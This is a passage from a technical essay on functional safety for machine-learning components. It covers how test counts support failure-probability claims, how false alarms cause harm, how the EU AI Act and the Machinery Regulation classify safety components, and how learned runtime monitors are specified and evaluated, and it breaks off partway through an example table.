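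A detector can also lose an object in a single frame and find it in all the others, a problem that *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) addresses. At 80% recall, the function almost never fails if every vehicle is missed in a scattered fifth of its frames, because the tracker bridges the gaps, but it fails on one demand in five if one vehicle in five is missed in every frame.

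Recall also depends on the mix of pictures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that YOLOv8, a common object detector, found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. When a learned gate rejected pictures in which the detector had probably overlooked someone, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted pictures. But recall averaged only 34.2% over six collections of unusual pictures, though it was 71.4% for the collection showing bad weather.

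A failure probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated *operational profile*, which is how often each situation occurs in use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in testing as in real operation. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) includes the profile in a reliability measure for trained classifiers. In the gas example, moving both layers to a coast where 40% of leaks happen in strong wind would raise the detector's average miss rate from 20% to 35% and the shutdown's failure probability from 0.002 to about 0.007. The two layers would then leave about 0.0005 injuries a year, nearly five times the target.

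Ordinary recall gives every object the same weight, whether or not missing it would matter. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall that gives more weight to more dangerous objects. This measure is better for choosing between detectors, but it is not a probability of failure on demand.

Detection time also matters. If the gas reaches a source of ignition after 60 seconds and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, the detector has 40 seconds. A test that gives it two minutes of video will count some detections that would have come too late as successes.

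Finally, the detector only helps if something acts on its output. Suppose that, to save money, the plant has the detector close the same valve as the shutdown, and that half of the shutdown's failures happen because this valve sticks. The detector can't help in those cases, so its conditional failure rate is at least 50%, the break-even point. If it also misses a fifth of the remaining leaks, the rate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%, even though the network detects leaks as well as before.

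### How many tests a claim needs

A tester can avoid most of these problems by testing the whole chain, from the leak to the closed valve, and recording one result per leak. Claiming a lower failure probability in the safety case then requires more tests.

If a function fails on a fraction q of demands and the demands are independent, it passes N tests in a row with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below q, the tester needs so many passes that a function with exactly this failure probability would achieve them at most 5% of the time:

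(1 − q)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

For q = 0.1, at least 29 passes are needed, because 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 is still above 0.05 and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047 is below it. For small q, the required number of passes is close to 3/q, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

For a continuous function, q is replaced by λ, the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The probability of running for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT), so the tester needs about 3/λ failure-free hours for 95% confidence. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives 4.6 as the factor for 99% confidence. The limits in the table are the upper ends of the SIL 1, 2 and 3 bands.

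| Claimed limit | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per demand | 29 demands | 44 demands |
| 0.01 per demand | 299 demands | 459 demands |
| 0.001 per demand | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours (342 years) | 4.6 million hours (525 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |

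Hours from several copies of the system can be added together. A thousand robots would accumulate three million hours in about four months, provided they all run the same software in the conditions the manufacturer's claim covers.

Tests on this scale are feasible for some systems. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 0.001 at 99% confidence. The British nuclear regulator accepts such tests only in addition to good development practice.

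The gas detector needs far fewer tests because the safety case only requires it to miss fewer than half of the leaks that get past the shutdown. Five detections out of five are enough to show this with 95% confidence. A detector that misses one in five would often fail such a short test, so a fairer plan is 20 leaks with at most five misses. Finding these leaks is difficult because one gets past the shutdown at this plant only once in 5,000 years. The testers therefore have to stage or simulate them, and they have to know what such leaks would look like.

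Two layers tested separately may still fail together. Bishop and Povyakalo's method assumes the worst overlap between software failures that the test results allow. For two programs that cause harm only when both fail, their bound depends on the sum of the two test counts. If each program passes 1,500 tests, the 95% bound on the probability that both fail is about 0.001. Multiplying the individual bounds of 0.002 would give 0.000004, but this requires showing that the programs fail independently.

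### Assumptions that trained models strain

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508 sets for this kind of testing of low-demand functions. The test cases must have the same distribution as real demands, the runs must be independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and the tester must be able to detect every failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, all without failure. Neither 29 tests for a limit of 0.1 nor the 20 staged leaks would meet this minimum, even if the statistics were sound.

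A reactor protection system meets these conditions fairly well. Engineers can list the events that should trigger it, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant. The software normally restarts from the same state after each shutdown, so one run does not influence the next. The correct response is also easy to determine, because every simulated event should shut down the reactor.

The distribution of demands is much harder to determine for a detector that observes the open world. Ladkin insists that past and future inputs must match exactly, because a single unusual input missing from the records may make the software fail. In one case he describes, developers had assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning in any way, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer. Those developers missed the dependency even though they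 had tried to avoid it and could inspect their own code. The developer of a neural network is much less likely to notice that the network relies on, say, the colour of the pipes at the test site.

Tests are less independent when their data come from a few recordings. Three hundred clips cut from videos of 30 leaks are closer to 30 demands than to 300. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a way to calculate how much confidence remains if the tester doubts that the tests were independent.

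Salako and Muhammad carried out such a calculation for a monitor with no recorded failures. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. With any doubt about that assumption, confidence at first rose with each further success, but then fell and eventually approached zero. Confidence can fall in this way because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy. The result implies that more driving on the same quiet roads cannot replace evidence about difficult ones. It does not imply that long test runs are harmful, because the calculation takes the worst case among all the assumptions an assessor has not ruled out.

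Detecting every failure is also harder for a car than for the reactor. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, including how other drivers might have reacted. Whether the braking is labelled necessary therefore depends on the simulation, and Salako and Muhammad's statistics do not cover errors in these labels.

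Trained models most obviously violate the condition of no failures. If the reactor software fails a test, its developers correct it and start the whole test series again. A detector that misses one leak in five will routinely fail tests. Its testers can allow for a stated number of misses, as in the plan with 20 leaks, but they cannot retrain it on the missed leaks and still count the earlier passes, because retraining can change the output for any input. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the time between significant software updates or changes in the environment, unless the assessor uses a model that accounts for such changes.

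### Functions that limit harm after an accident

The layers discussed so far either stop the harm or fail to. Sprinklers, smoke extraction and evacuation alarms act after an accident has begun and only make its consequences less severe. Jahanian calls these *mitigation functions*. The simple product does not suit them, because an accident can end in several ways and mitigation functions often share equipment.

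His method starts with a list of subsystems that work or fail independently of each other, and a table of which function needs which subsystem. Each subsystem is either available or not, so *l* subsystems have 2ˡ possible combinations. For each combination, the engineer calculates how often an accident would coincide with it, which functions would still work and how severe the outcome would be. Adding up the combinations gives a frequency for each severity. The engineer then lowers the failure probability of the function in question until every frequency is within its limit. The highest failure probability that meets every limit is the target PFD, which determines the SIL.

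Jahanian applies this to fires in a six-kilometre road tunnel, which occur 0.7 times a year. Ten subsystems, with 1,024 combinations, support five functions: automatic and manual fire suppression, automatic and manual smoke extraction, and evacuation. The company tolerates a fatal outcome 0.001 times a year and permanent disabilities 0.01 times a year. If automatic smoke extraction has a PFD of 0.1, fatal outcomes occur 0.024 times a year. At 0.004 they occur 0.000975 times a year and all limits hold, so the function needs SIL 2. (A later passage in the paper gives the target as 0.0021, which is also SIL 2.)

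In this model, people die only if both kinds of smoke extraction and the evacuation fail, but all three depend on the same plant control system. With Jahanian's figures, multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent gives less than a tenth of the correct frequency. A target of about 0.04 would then look sufficient, and the tunnel would get a SIL 1 function where it needs SIL 2.

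The model also allows a removal test. One subsystem, a set of cameras with image processing, can raise the alarm about a fire and is needed only for manual fire suppression. Without the cameras, the frequency of permanent disabilities rises from 0.0083 to about 0.0085 a year, still within the limit, and the frequency of deaths does not change. The cameras are therefore a risk reducer. But this result assumes that the operator can learn about the fire some other way before starting the smoke extraction or the evacuation. If those two functions also needed the cameras, deaths would rise to about 0.0011 a year, above the limit even with the cameras in place. The cameras would then be a protective measure, and the table of functions and subsystems would have to show this.

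Mitigation comes in degrees, but a single PFD can only separate success from failure, so Jahanian sets a threshold for success. For example, a ventilation damper with many slats might count as open if at least 60% of them open. His formula also leaves out how well a function performs when all its parts are available. He cites a technical report on fire and gas systems that combines PFD with the coverage of the sensors and the effectiveness of the equipment they trigger. A learned detector's recall resembles coverage more than PFD, because it reflects what the detector misses while working. An engineer who entered only the hardware's PFD for a gas camera would assume that the network recognises every leak.

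### The harm that false alarms cause

The formulas so far leave out the harm a protective measure can do by acting when it should not. If the detector closes the valve *a* times per year when there is no leak, and each such closure injures someone with probability *h*, the operator has to add *a* × *h* to the residual frequency.

Suppose one in 100,000 sudden closures causes a pressure surge that injures someone. One false alarm a month would then add 12 × 0.00001 = 0.00012 injuries a year, more than the whole target. Even if the detector's misses are independent of the shutdown's failures, so that leaks cause only 0.00004 injuries a year, the plant can have no more than six false alarms a year without exceeding the target. The detector would correctly report a leak only once in 12 or 13 years, so at one false alarm a month, operators would see about 150 false alarms for each real one and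 might well switch the detector off.

False-positive rates that look low in a research paper can be far too high for this purpose. A detector that checks one picture a second and wrongly reports gas in 5% of them would produce 4,320 false reports a day. Many of these would come in clusters. The controller could wait for several reports in a row before acting, but waiting uses up part of the 40 seconds.

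An operator's records also need to distinguish false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with those who know only that something failed. In one of their scenarios, a monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the kind of failure, and can justify a minimum rate for each kind, needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the worst case. The analysis that ignores the kind of failure gives about a thousandth of that number. If the assessor cannot justify those minimum rates, no number of correct decisions is enough. An assessor with incomplete records can still make a safe claim by calculating the result for every possible split between false alarms and misses and using the worst one.

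The developer can reduce false alarms by setting the detector to respond only to clearly visible gas. The detector will then miss more leaks, particularly thin clouds in strong wind, which the shutdown is also most likely to miss. A safety case should therefore combine a recall figure with a false-alarm rate only if both come from the same version of the network at the same setting.

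## How European law defines a safety component

In the European Union, the legal duties of a gas detector's manufacturer depend partly on whether the detector is a *safety component*. Lawmakers define this category by what a component is for and what happens when it fails. The definition contains no failure probabilities, so working out how much credit the detector deserves in a safety case does not settle which duties apply.

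The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses the category of safety component to help determine which AI systems are "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system is, roughly, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. Its duties include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, keeping technical documentation and making human oversight possible. Under Article 6(1), an AI system inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, the product is covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The listed laws include those on toys, lifts, medical devices and cars. An AI system that is itself such a product can also be high-risk.

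### The intent test and the consequence test

Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the definition with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if it passes either of two tests:

- **Intent:** its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
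- **Consequence:** its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

The 2024 text already contained both alternatives but did not explain what a "safety function" was. The lawmakers state in a recital that they added the explanation because providers could not tell whether their systems qualified, and because the high-risk class might have grown beyond what the risks justified.

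The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which deal with safety components. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude it.

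The exclusion therefore has little effect. A system with no safety purpose already fails the intent test, and if its failure would endanger people, Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion. The exclusion probably matters only for damage to property, which the definition mentions but Article 6(1b) does not.

| AI system | Safety purpose? | What its failure endangers | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
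| Camera network that stops a robot when someone walks up | yes | people | yes |
| Optimiser that can make a boiler produce carbon monoxide | no | people | yes, under Article 6(1b) |
| Optimiser that can wreck a press but hurt nobody | no | property | unclear |
| Music recommender in a toy | no | nothing | no |

For the press, a manufacturer could argue that Article 6(1a) excludes the optimiser and that nothing brings it back in. A market surveillance authority could reply that an optimiser that could wreck the press is not confined to "non-safety" aspects, since the definition treats danger to property as a matter of safety. The manufacturer has the better argument on the wording, because the lawmakers named property in the definition but not in Article 6(1a).

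### The Commission's draft guidelines

The most detailed official reading of these tests is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they should help companies predict how market surveillance authorities will classify a product.

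The draft guidelines need updating because they predate the amendment. They quote the 2024 definition, and their part on regulated products does not discuss Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted final guidelines as of 20 November 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year. The delay matters less for the intent test, because the amended definition uses almost the same words as the draft.

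The intent test depends on the provider's stated purpose, which the European Commission judges from the instructions, technical documentation and advertising together. A sentence in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses does not help if the sales material promotes them.

One of the draft's examples closely resembles the camera above the robot cell. It is a vision system intended to prevent injury by detecting people in a robot cell and triggering a safe stop or a speed reduction. The European Commission counts it as a safety component without asking whether a laser scanner already reduces the risk enough. The camera therefore passes the intent test on the day the factory installs it, before anyone shrinks the scanner's field.

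The Commission also counts an AI system as a safety component if it supervises another system that performs a safety function, for example by using sensors to supervise a safety component in real time. On this reading, a network that detects dirt on the scanner's window is a safety component, although it cannot stop the robot. So is a system that detects when safety-related parts are worn and need replacing. In a safety case, either system may receive a large credit or none, depending on what else is in the maintenance plan.

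For the consequence test, the Commission interprets failure broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, loss of availability, gradual drift in performance and late outputs. "Endangerment" means an increase in hazard, for instance because the product stays in an unsafe state or a protective response does not happen. A theoretical possibility is not enough, and neither is financial loss or inconvenience.

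Lane assistance shows why the consequence test is needed. A car maker may offer it only to make driving more pleasant, with no safety purpose. But the Commission would treat it as a safety component because it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. The danger comes from wrong output rather than from the function's absence, since a driver can still steer with lane assistance switched off. The function may therefore pass the consequence test without getting any credit for reducing risk.

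The Commission's example of a household gas appliance is harder to apply. An AI system that optimises combustion for energy efficiency is still a safety component if the appliance's design allows a failure of the system to produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. A system that only learns the household's heating schedule is not a safety component if the worst result of its failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

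The Commission's description of endangerment as an increase in hazard suggests that the optimiser could still endanger people if the appliance also had a conventional sensor that shuts off the gas when carbon monoxide rises, though the manufacturer could argue that the shut-off prevents this. Suppose the shut-off fails once in 1,000 demands. If dangerous combustion occurs once in 100 years, harm occurs 0.00001 times a year. If a faulty optimiser raises dangerous combustion to once a year, harm occurs 0.001 times a year, which is 100 times as often, even with the shut-off working as designed. A manufacturer who wants to keep the optimiser out of the category would do better to limit the fuel and air settings it can select, so that it cannot produce dangerous combustion.

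### Third-party assessment and the 2028 deadline

A safety component is a high-risk system only if the law that governs the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation (usually a "notified body") checks that the product meets the legal requirements. EU product laws draw on eight main assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer alone checks the product. The other modules involve a notified body, either directly or through the modules they are combined with.

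Some laws allow module A only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. The Commission treats this restricted use of module A, a form of self-assessment, as equivalent to a third-party requirement. A toy maker who takes this route can avoid a notified body, but its AI safety component is still high-risk.

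The result is different for a smart thermostat that falls under the radio equipment law alone. That law lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves, even without harmonised standards. It may still require a third party to assess the thermostat's use of the radio spectrum, but the new Article 6(1c) disregards assessments required solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. If a failure of the thermostat's AI could dangerously overheat a room, the AI could therefore be a safety component without being high-risk.

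The amendment also confirms that manufacturers need not hire a notified body just because a product contains a high-risk AI system. However, those who assess their own product must have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as still under development. A quality management standard does not cover the technical requirements, so manufacturers cannot currently use it to qualify for self-assessment.

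The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally provided. They cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Machinery after the amendment

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk systems in products under Section A of Annex I, but not to those in products under Section B, which already contained the laws on cars and aircraft. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B. This regulation covers industrial robots and most other machines.

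The AI Act still determines whether the network in a robot cell is a high-risk safety component, but the resulting duties will come from machinery law. The amended Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers given by lawmakers. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028, so the change of section does not give machinery makers a later deadline.

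Until machinery standards for these requirements exist, a manufacturer can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. If a high-risk system complies with them, authorities must presume that it also meets the corresponding machinery requirements. The manufacturer therefore does not have to wait for two sets of standards, although both sets depend on the same unfinished work.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly. Among other things, the component must be on the market independently of the machine. A person detector that a supplier sells to robot makers can meet this definition, but one that a robot maker builds into its own machine cannot. The European Commission considers the AI Act's definition independent of all such sector definitions, so the built-in detector can be a safety component under the AI Act even though it isn't one under the Machinery Regulation.

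### Does "self-evolving behaviour" include a frozen model?

Whether a machine needs third-party assessment depends on the categories in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A notified body must take part in assessing products in Part A. The manufacturer may use module A for products in Part B if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and can always use module A for products in neither part.

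Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, but only with respect to those systems. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most person detectors are *frozen*, meaning that they learn during development and their parameters no longer change when the product is in use. Lawyers and engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a frozen model's behaviour is self-evolving.

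The narrow reading covers only models that continue to learn in operation. It fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" and another passage in the regulation, which requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour over its life. The drafting history also gives it some support, because the Commission's 2021 proposal listed all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and the lawmakers later replaced this with the present wording. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that "may" adapt after deployment and therefore plainly covers frozen ones, whereas the machinery categories lack this qualifier.

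On the broad reading, the behaviour evolves during training, so the category covers any safety function that developers obtained by machine learning. The words "or partially" leave some room for this reading. The drafting history does not rule it out, since the lawmakers may only have wanted to remove conventional software from the list. The practical argument is stronger. A trained detector is as hard to assess after it is frozen as before, because freezing it does not make its specification more explicit or its code more informative. A category limited to continual learning would also be almost empty, because TR 5469 allows continued learning only for AI that cannot affect a safety function, while the category requires AI that ensures one.

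The official texts of 2026 do not resolve the disagreement. The Commission's draft mentions the machinery categories and gives the robot-cell example but does not explain "self-evolving". The amendment changes three articles of the Machinery Regulation but not the wording of the categories.

The choice between the readings matters most for detectors that robot makers build into their own machines. Part B lists protective devices that detect people, so a frozen detector sold separately would need either a notified body or full harmonised standards even on the narrow reading. It would also be high-risk on either reading, because the Commission's draft treats both parts of the annex as meeting the third-party condition. Industrial robots themselves appear in neither part. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could therefore assess a built-in frozen detector without a notified body, and the detector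 would not be high-risk under the AI Act, whereas on the broad reading it would need a notified body and would be high-risk.

The narrow reading follows the wording more closely, but it has an odd result: a robot maker could avoid the strictest procedure by building the detector instead of buying it. A manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading should record the reasons and keep evidence that the model cannot change in use. If a court or the Commission later adopts the broad reading, the manufacturer will need a notified body. Planning for that during development is easier than reconstructing the training data and test records afterwards.

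### Legal status and credit

Classifying a system as a safety component triggers legal duties but sets no target for how often it may fail. A detector that misses one leak in five and one that misses one in 5,000 fall into the same category if they have the same purpose. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but it does not define "appropriate" as a safety integrity level (SIL), an average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFDavg) or a number of dangerous failures per hour.

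A component can therefore be a safety component in law and receive no credit in the risk calculation. In the gas-leak example, the infrared detector is only a risk reducer once the plant has the better shutdown. Its purpose is still to recognise escaping gas and close a valve, and the Commission's examples of safety components include AI that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. If the detector is part of a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, its provider has all the high-risk duties, even though the safety case does not need the detector.

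A protective measure inside a regulated product will normally pass the consequence test, whatever its provider calls it. If the claim of tolerable risk depends on a component, that component's failure raises the risk above the tolerable level, which almost by definition endangers someone. Outside regulated products, a component can be a protective measure without being a safety component in law. For example, a plant operator might train a network on its own pressure data and rely on its warnings to reduce risk by a factor of 5. That network needs a failure target in the safety case, even if no product law in Annex I applies to it.

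The author of a safety case therefore cannot take a value for *p* in the risk formula from a conformity certificate. The certificate may support the argument with evidence about data quality, testing and documentation, but the author needs another source for the miss rate under the relevant conditions. A component may also still need an integrity requirement even if the product has a low legal classification.

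A change in credit can also change who is legally responsible. Suppose a supplier sells the camera network only for counting finished parts, but a factory engineer connects it to the robot's speed control and shrinks the scanner's field. The factory has changed the network's intended purpose. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, as the European Commission summarises it, a user who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose may take on the provider's obligations. The details will depend on how machinery law adopts these rules, but the engineer's change should prompt a legal review as well as a new risk calculation.

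### Systems made of several AI modules or agents

Whether a product is high-risk also depends on what counts as one system. Under the Commission's draft, several AI systems that form part of a more complex one count as a single system for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. A provider therefore could not divide a product into modules with modest tasks and argue that none of them is high-risk. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons finds this especially helpful for agentic systems, in which modules interact and share the work, because it prevents providers from splitting them up artificially. The law firm Arthur Cox also reads the draft to mean that complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole.

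A recruitment tool might have one agent that converts CVs to a common format, one that scores them and one that writes the shortlist. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the converter might qualify if it stood alone. The converter loses the exemption if the tool as a whole influences key aspects of the hiring decision. Adding a person at the end does not by itself take the tool out of the high-risk class, because human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026).

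The draft states this rule only for Annex III. Its part on regulated products has no equivalent, and the definition of a safety component refers to individual components. In a robot cell, one network might find people in the image, another predict where they will walk, and a third choose the arm's speed. Even with the work split this way, each network probably qualifies as a safety component without any rule about combinations, because the Commission's list of safety functions includes detecting a dangerous situation, limiting harm and controlling another safety system.

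The missing rule matters more for a module that has no safety purpose. If a fourth network plans the arm's route to save time, a whole-system approach would include it, but a component-by-component approach would do so only if its failure endangers someone. To exclude it under the second approach, the provider would have to show, for example, that the planner cannot delay the detector by using up their shared processor, and cannot command a movement that the safety functions are too slow to stop. If the planner and the detector are two outputs of the same trained network, a legal boundary between them would be hard to defend, because they share most of their parameters and retraining one can change the other.

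A safety case has to analyse the parts of the robot cell separately even where the law treats them as one, because the legal classification does not show whether the detector or the scanner reduces the risk, or whether a single fault could disable both.

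## When the monitor itself is learned

Engineers who use a trained model in a dangerous machine usually try to avoid relying on it by adding a separate *monitor*, which checks the model's inputs or outputs and brings the machine to a safe state when something goes wrong. If the monitor is conventional, the safety case can rely on it alone, and nobody has to prove how often the model fails. But if the monitor is also trained, the safety case relies on a second trained model, so the difficulties with specification and testing return.

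### How a monitor takes over the integrity level

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes this arrangement as the first of five ways to reconcile a trained component with functional safety standards. A risk analysis first assigns an integrity level to the model's function. The designers then add a mechanism outside the model that detects dangerous situations and either stops the model's software or replaces its output with a value they chose in advance as safe. If this mechanism is independent enough, it takes over the whole integrity level, and the model counts as not safety-related.

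Suppose a trained planner chooses the speed of a robot arm. Under the risk analysis, the arm must never move faster than 0.25 metres per second while someone is in the swept area, and this requirement is rated SIL 2. A conventional monitor reads the laser scanner's signal, measures the arm's speed with its own sensor, and cuts the power if the arm breaks the limit. The monitor has to meet SIL 2, but the planner needs no integrity level, because whatever it outputs, the arm either stays within the limit or is stopped.

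Morikawa and Matsubara refer to IEC 61508 for the independence condition. Engineers must look for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to another. A speed sensor or processor shared by the planner and the monitor could cause such a failure. Engineers usually look for these problems with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Morikawa and Matsubara require engineers to remove the underlying causes, so recording a shared sensor in the table is not enough.

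The ECSS standards, written jointly by Europe's space agencies and space industry, have a similar rule. According to the ECSS *Machine learning handbook* (2024), software belongs to criticality category A, the strictest, if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing compensates for it. If other software compensates for the failure, the original software drops to category B, but the compensating software must meet category A.

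Suppose the robot cell has no scanner, and a camera network tells the monitor whether anyone is within reach. Conventional code still compares the speed with the limit, but only when the network reports a person, so the SIL 2 requirement applies to the network. Adding a third network to watch the second would only move the requirement to the third, and so on until it reached a component that could meet it. For spacecraft, the ECSS handbook covers machine learning for every criticality category except A, so it offers no guidance for a learned monitor that has to compensate for a catastrophic failure.

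The FMEA also becomes harder. A gap in the training data, such as the missing pictures of kneeling people, can be a common cause of failure if both networks learned from that data. The ECSS template lists failures such as "performed wrongly" or "wrong timing" for each function separately, so an engineer could fill in a row for each network without noticing that the same gap can cause both failures.

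### Four kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they observe and in how their designers decide when to raise an alarm.

| Monitor | Input | Alarm when | Specified without training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope check | measured quantities, the model's output | a value crosses a fixed limit | yes |
| Out-of-distribution detector | the model's input or internal signals | the input is too unlike the training data | no |
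| Uncertainty estimate | the model's output scores | the model's confidence is too low | only the threshold |
| Second trained model | the same scene, perhaps through another sensor | the two results differ too much | only the comparison rule |

**Envelope checks** are checks that engineers can write as rules, such as the speed limit in the robot cell. ECSS calls a set of such rules a *safety cage* and gives the example of a spacecraft approaching a target in orbit. A trained model uses camera images to estimate the distance to the target. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the estimate is outside this range, the spacecraft can switch to other sensors or move away.

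This check misses any error that stays within the range. If the range is ten metres wide, an estimate four metres off may pass. A narrower range would catch it but would also reject more good estimates. If the filter uses the model's own earlier estimates, a slowly growing error can shift the range along with it.

Rules are much harder to write for a model that interprets images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) explains that a rule needs another source of information about the scene, and computer vision often has no straightforward alternative to a neural network to provide it. Rules about the network's internal values do not help, because nobody can say what a given value means for safety.

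Engineers can still check whether the system is inside its *operational design domain*, the conditions they designed it for. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, these might include the aircraft's position, the weather and the brightness of the image. Such a check can prevent the system from being used in fog, but it does not detect when the system misses a runway in clear weather.

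**Out-of-distribution detectors** flag inputs that differ from the training data. During development, a program records features of the training pictures, often the signals they produce inside the network. In use, it measures how far each new picture lies from them and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Another version uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild pictures. If it rebuilds a picture badly, the picture is probably unlike the training data.

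Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. Their network labelled 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. As they changed the brightness in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the pictures stop being "in distribution". An alarm at the first step would reject many pictures that the network still labels correctly. Missing an error is more dangerous. The network also fails on some pictures that closely resemble its training data, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector would let all of them through.

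Guérin and colleagues therefore judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion and notes that models usually get some of their training pictures wrong. In Guérin and colleagues' experiments, monitors improved when their developers left those pictures out of the data that defined normal inputs.

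**Uncertainty estimates** use the model's own information about its output. A classifier typically gives each possible answer a score, and the scores add up to 1. The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the highest score is below, say, 0.9. A specification can set this threshold, but how often the model is right at a score of 0.9 depends on its training. The typical failure is a wrong answer with a high score, which Dario and colleagues describe as common in neural networks.

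A second trained model can catch a confident mistake by the first if its own answer is right. When the two disagree, the system can stop or give one result priority. ECSS describes a lunar lander that estimates its height with both a trained model and a conventional algorithm. The conventional estimate is less precise but more robust, so a referee program gives it more weight as the lander nears the surface. If both estimates came from trained models, the designers would have less reason to prefer one of them, and the system would raise no alarm if both made the same mistake.

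### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor's score for detecting errors does not show how many accidents it prevents. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. They give each situation a safety score and a mission score, which reflects how much useful work the system does. They then average the following differences over all situations, weighted by how likely each one is:

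- **Safety gain:** safety with the monitor minus safety without it.
- **Residual hazard:** safety with a perfect model minus safety with the real model and its monitor.
- **Availability cost:** useful work without the monitor minus useful work with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In practice, testers estimate all three from a labelled dataset or a simulation, so the results are only as representative as the test.

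In a hypothetical robot cell, a camera network slows the arm when someone is close, and a monitor stops the arm when it classifies the network's output as wrong. The table covers 1,000 working cycles. The safety score is 0 for an injury and 1 otherwise, and the mission score is 1 if the arm completes its cycle.

| Situation | Cycles | Injuries without monitor | Injuries with monitor | Cycles lost to the monitor |
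|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right, no alarm | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network right, false alarm | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Harmless error, alarm | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
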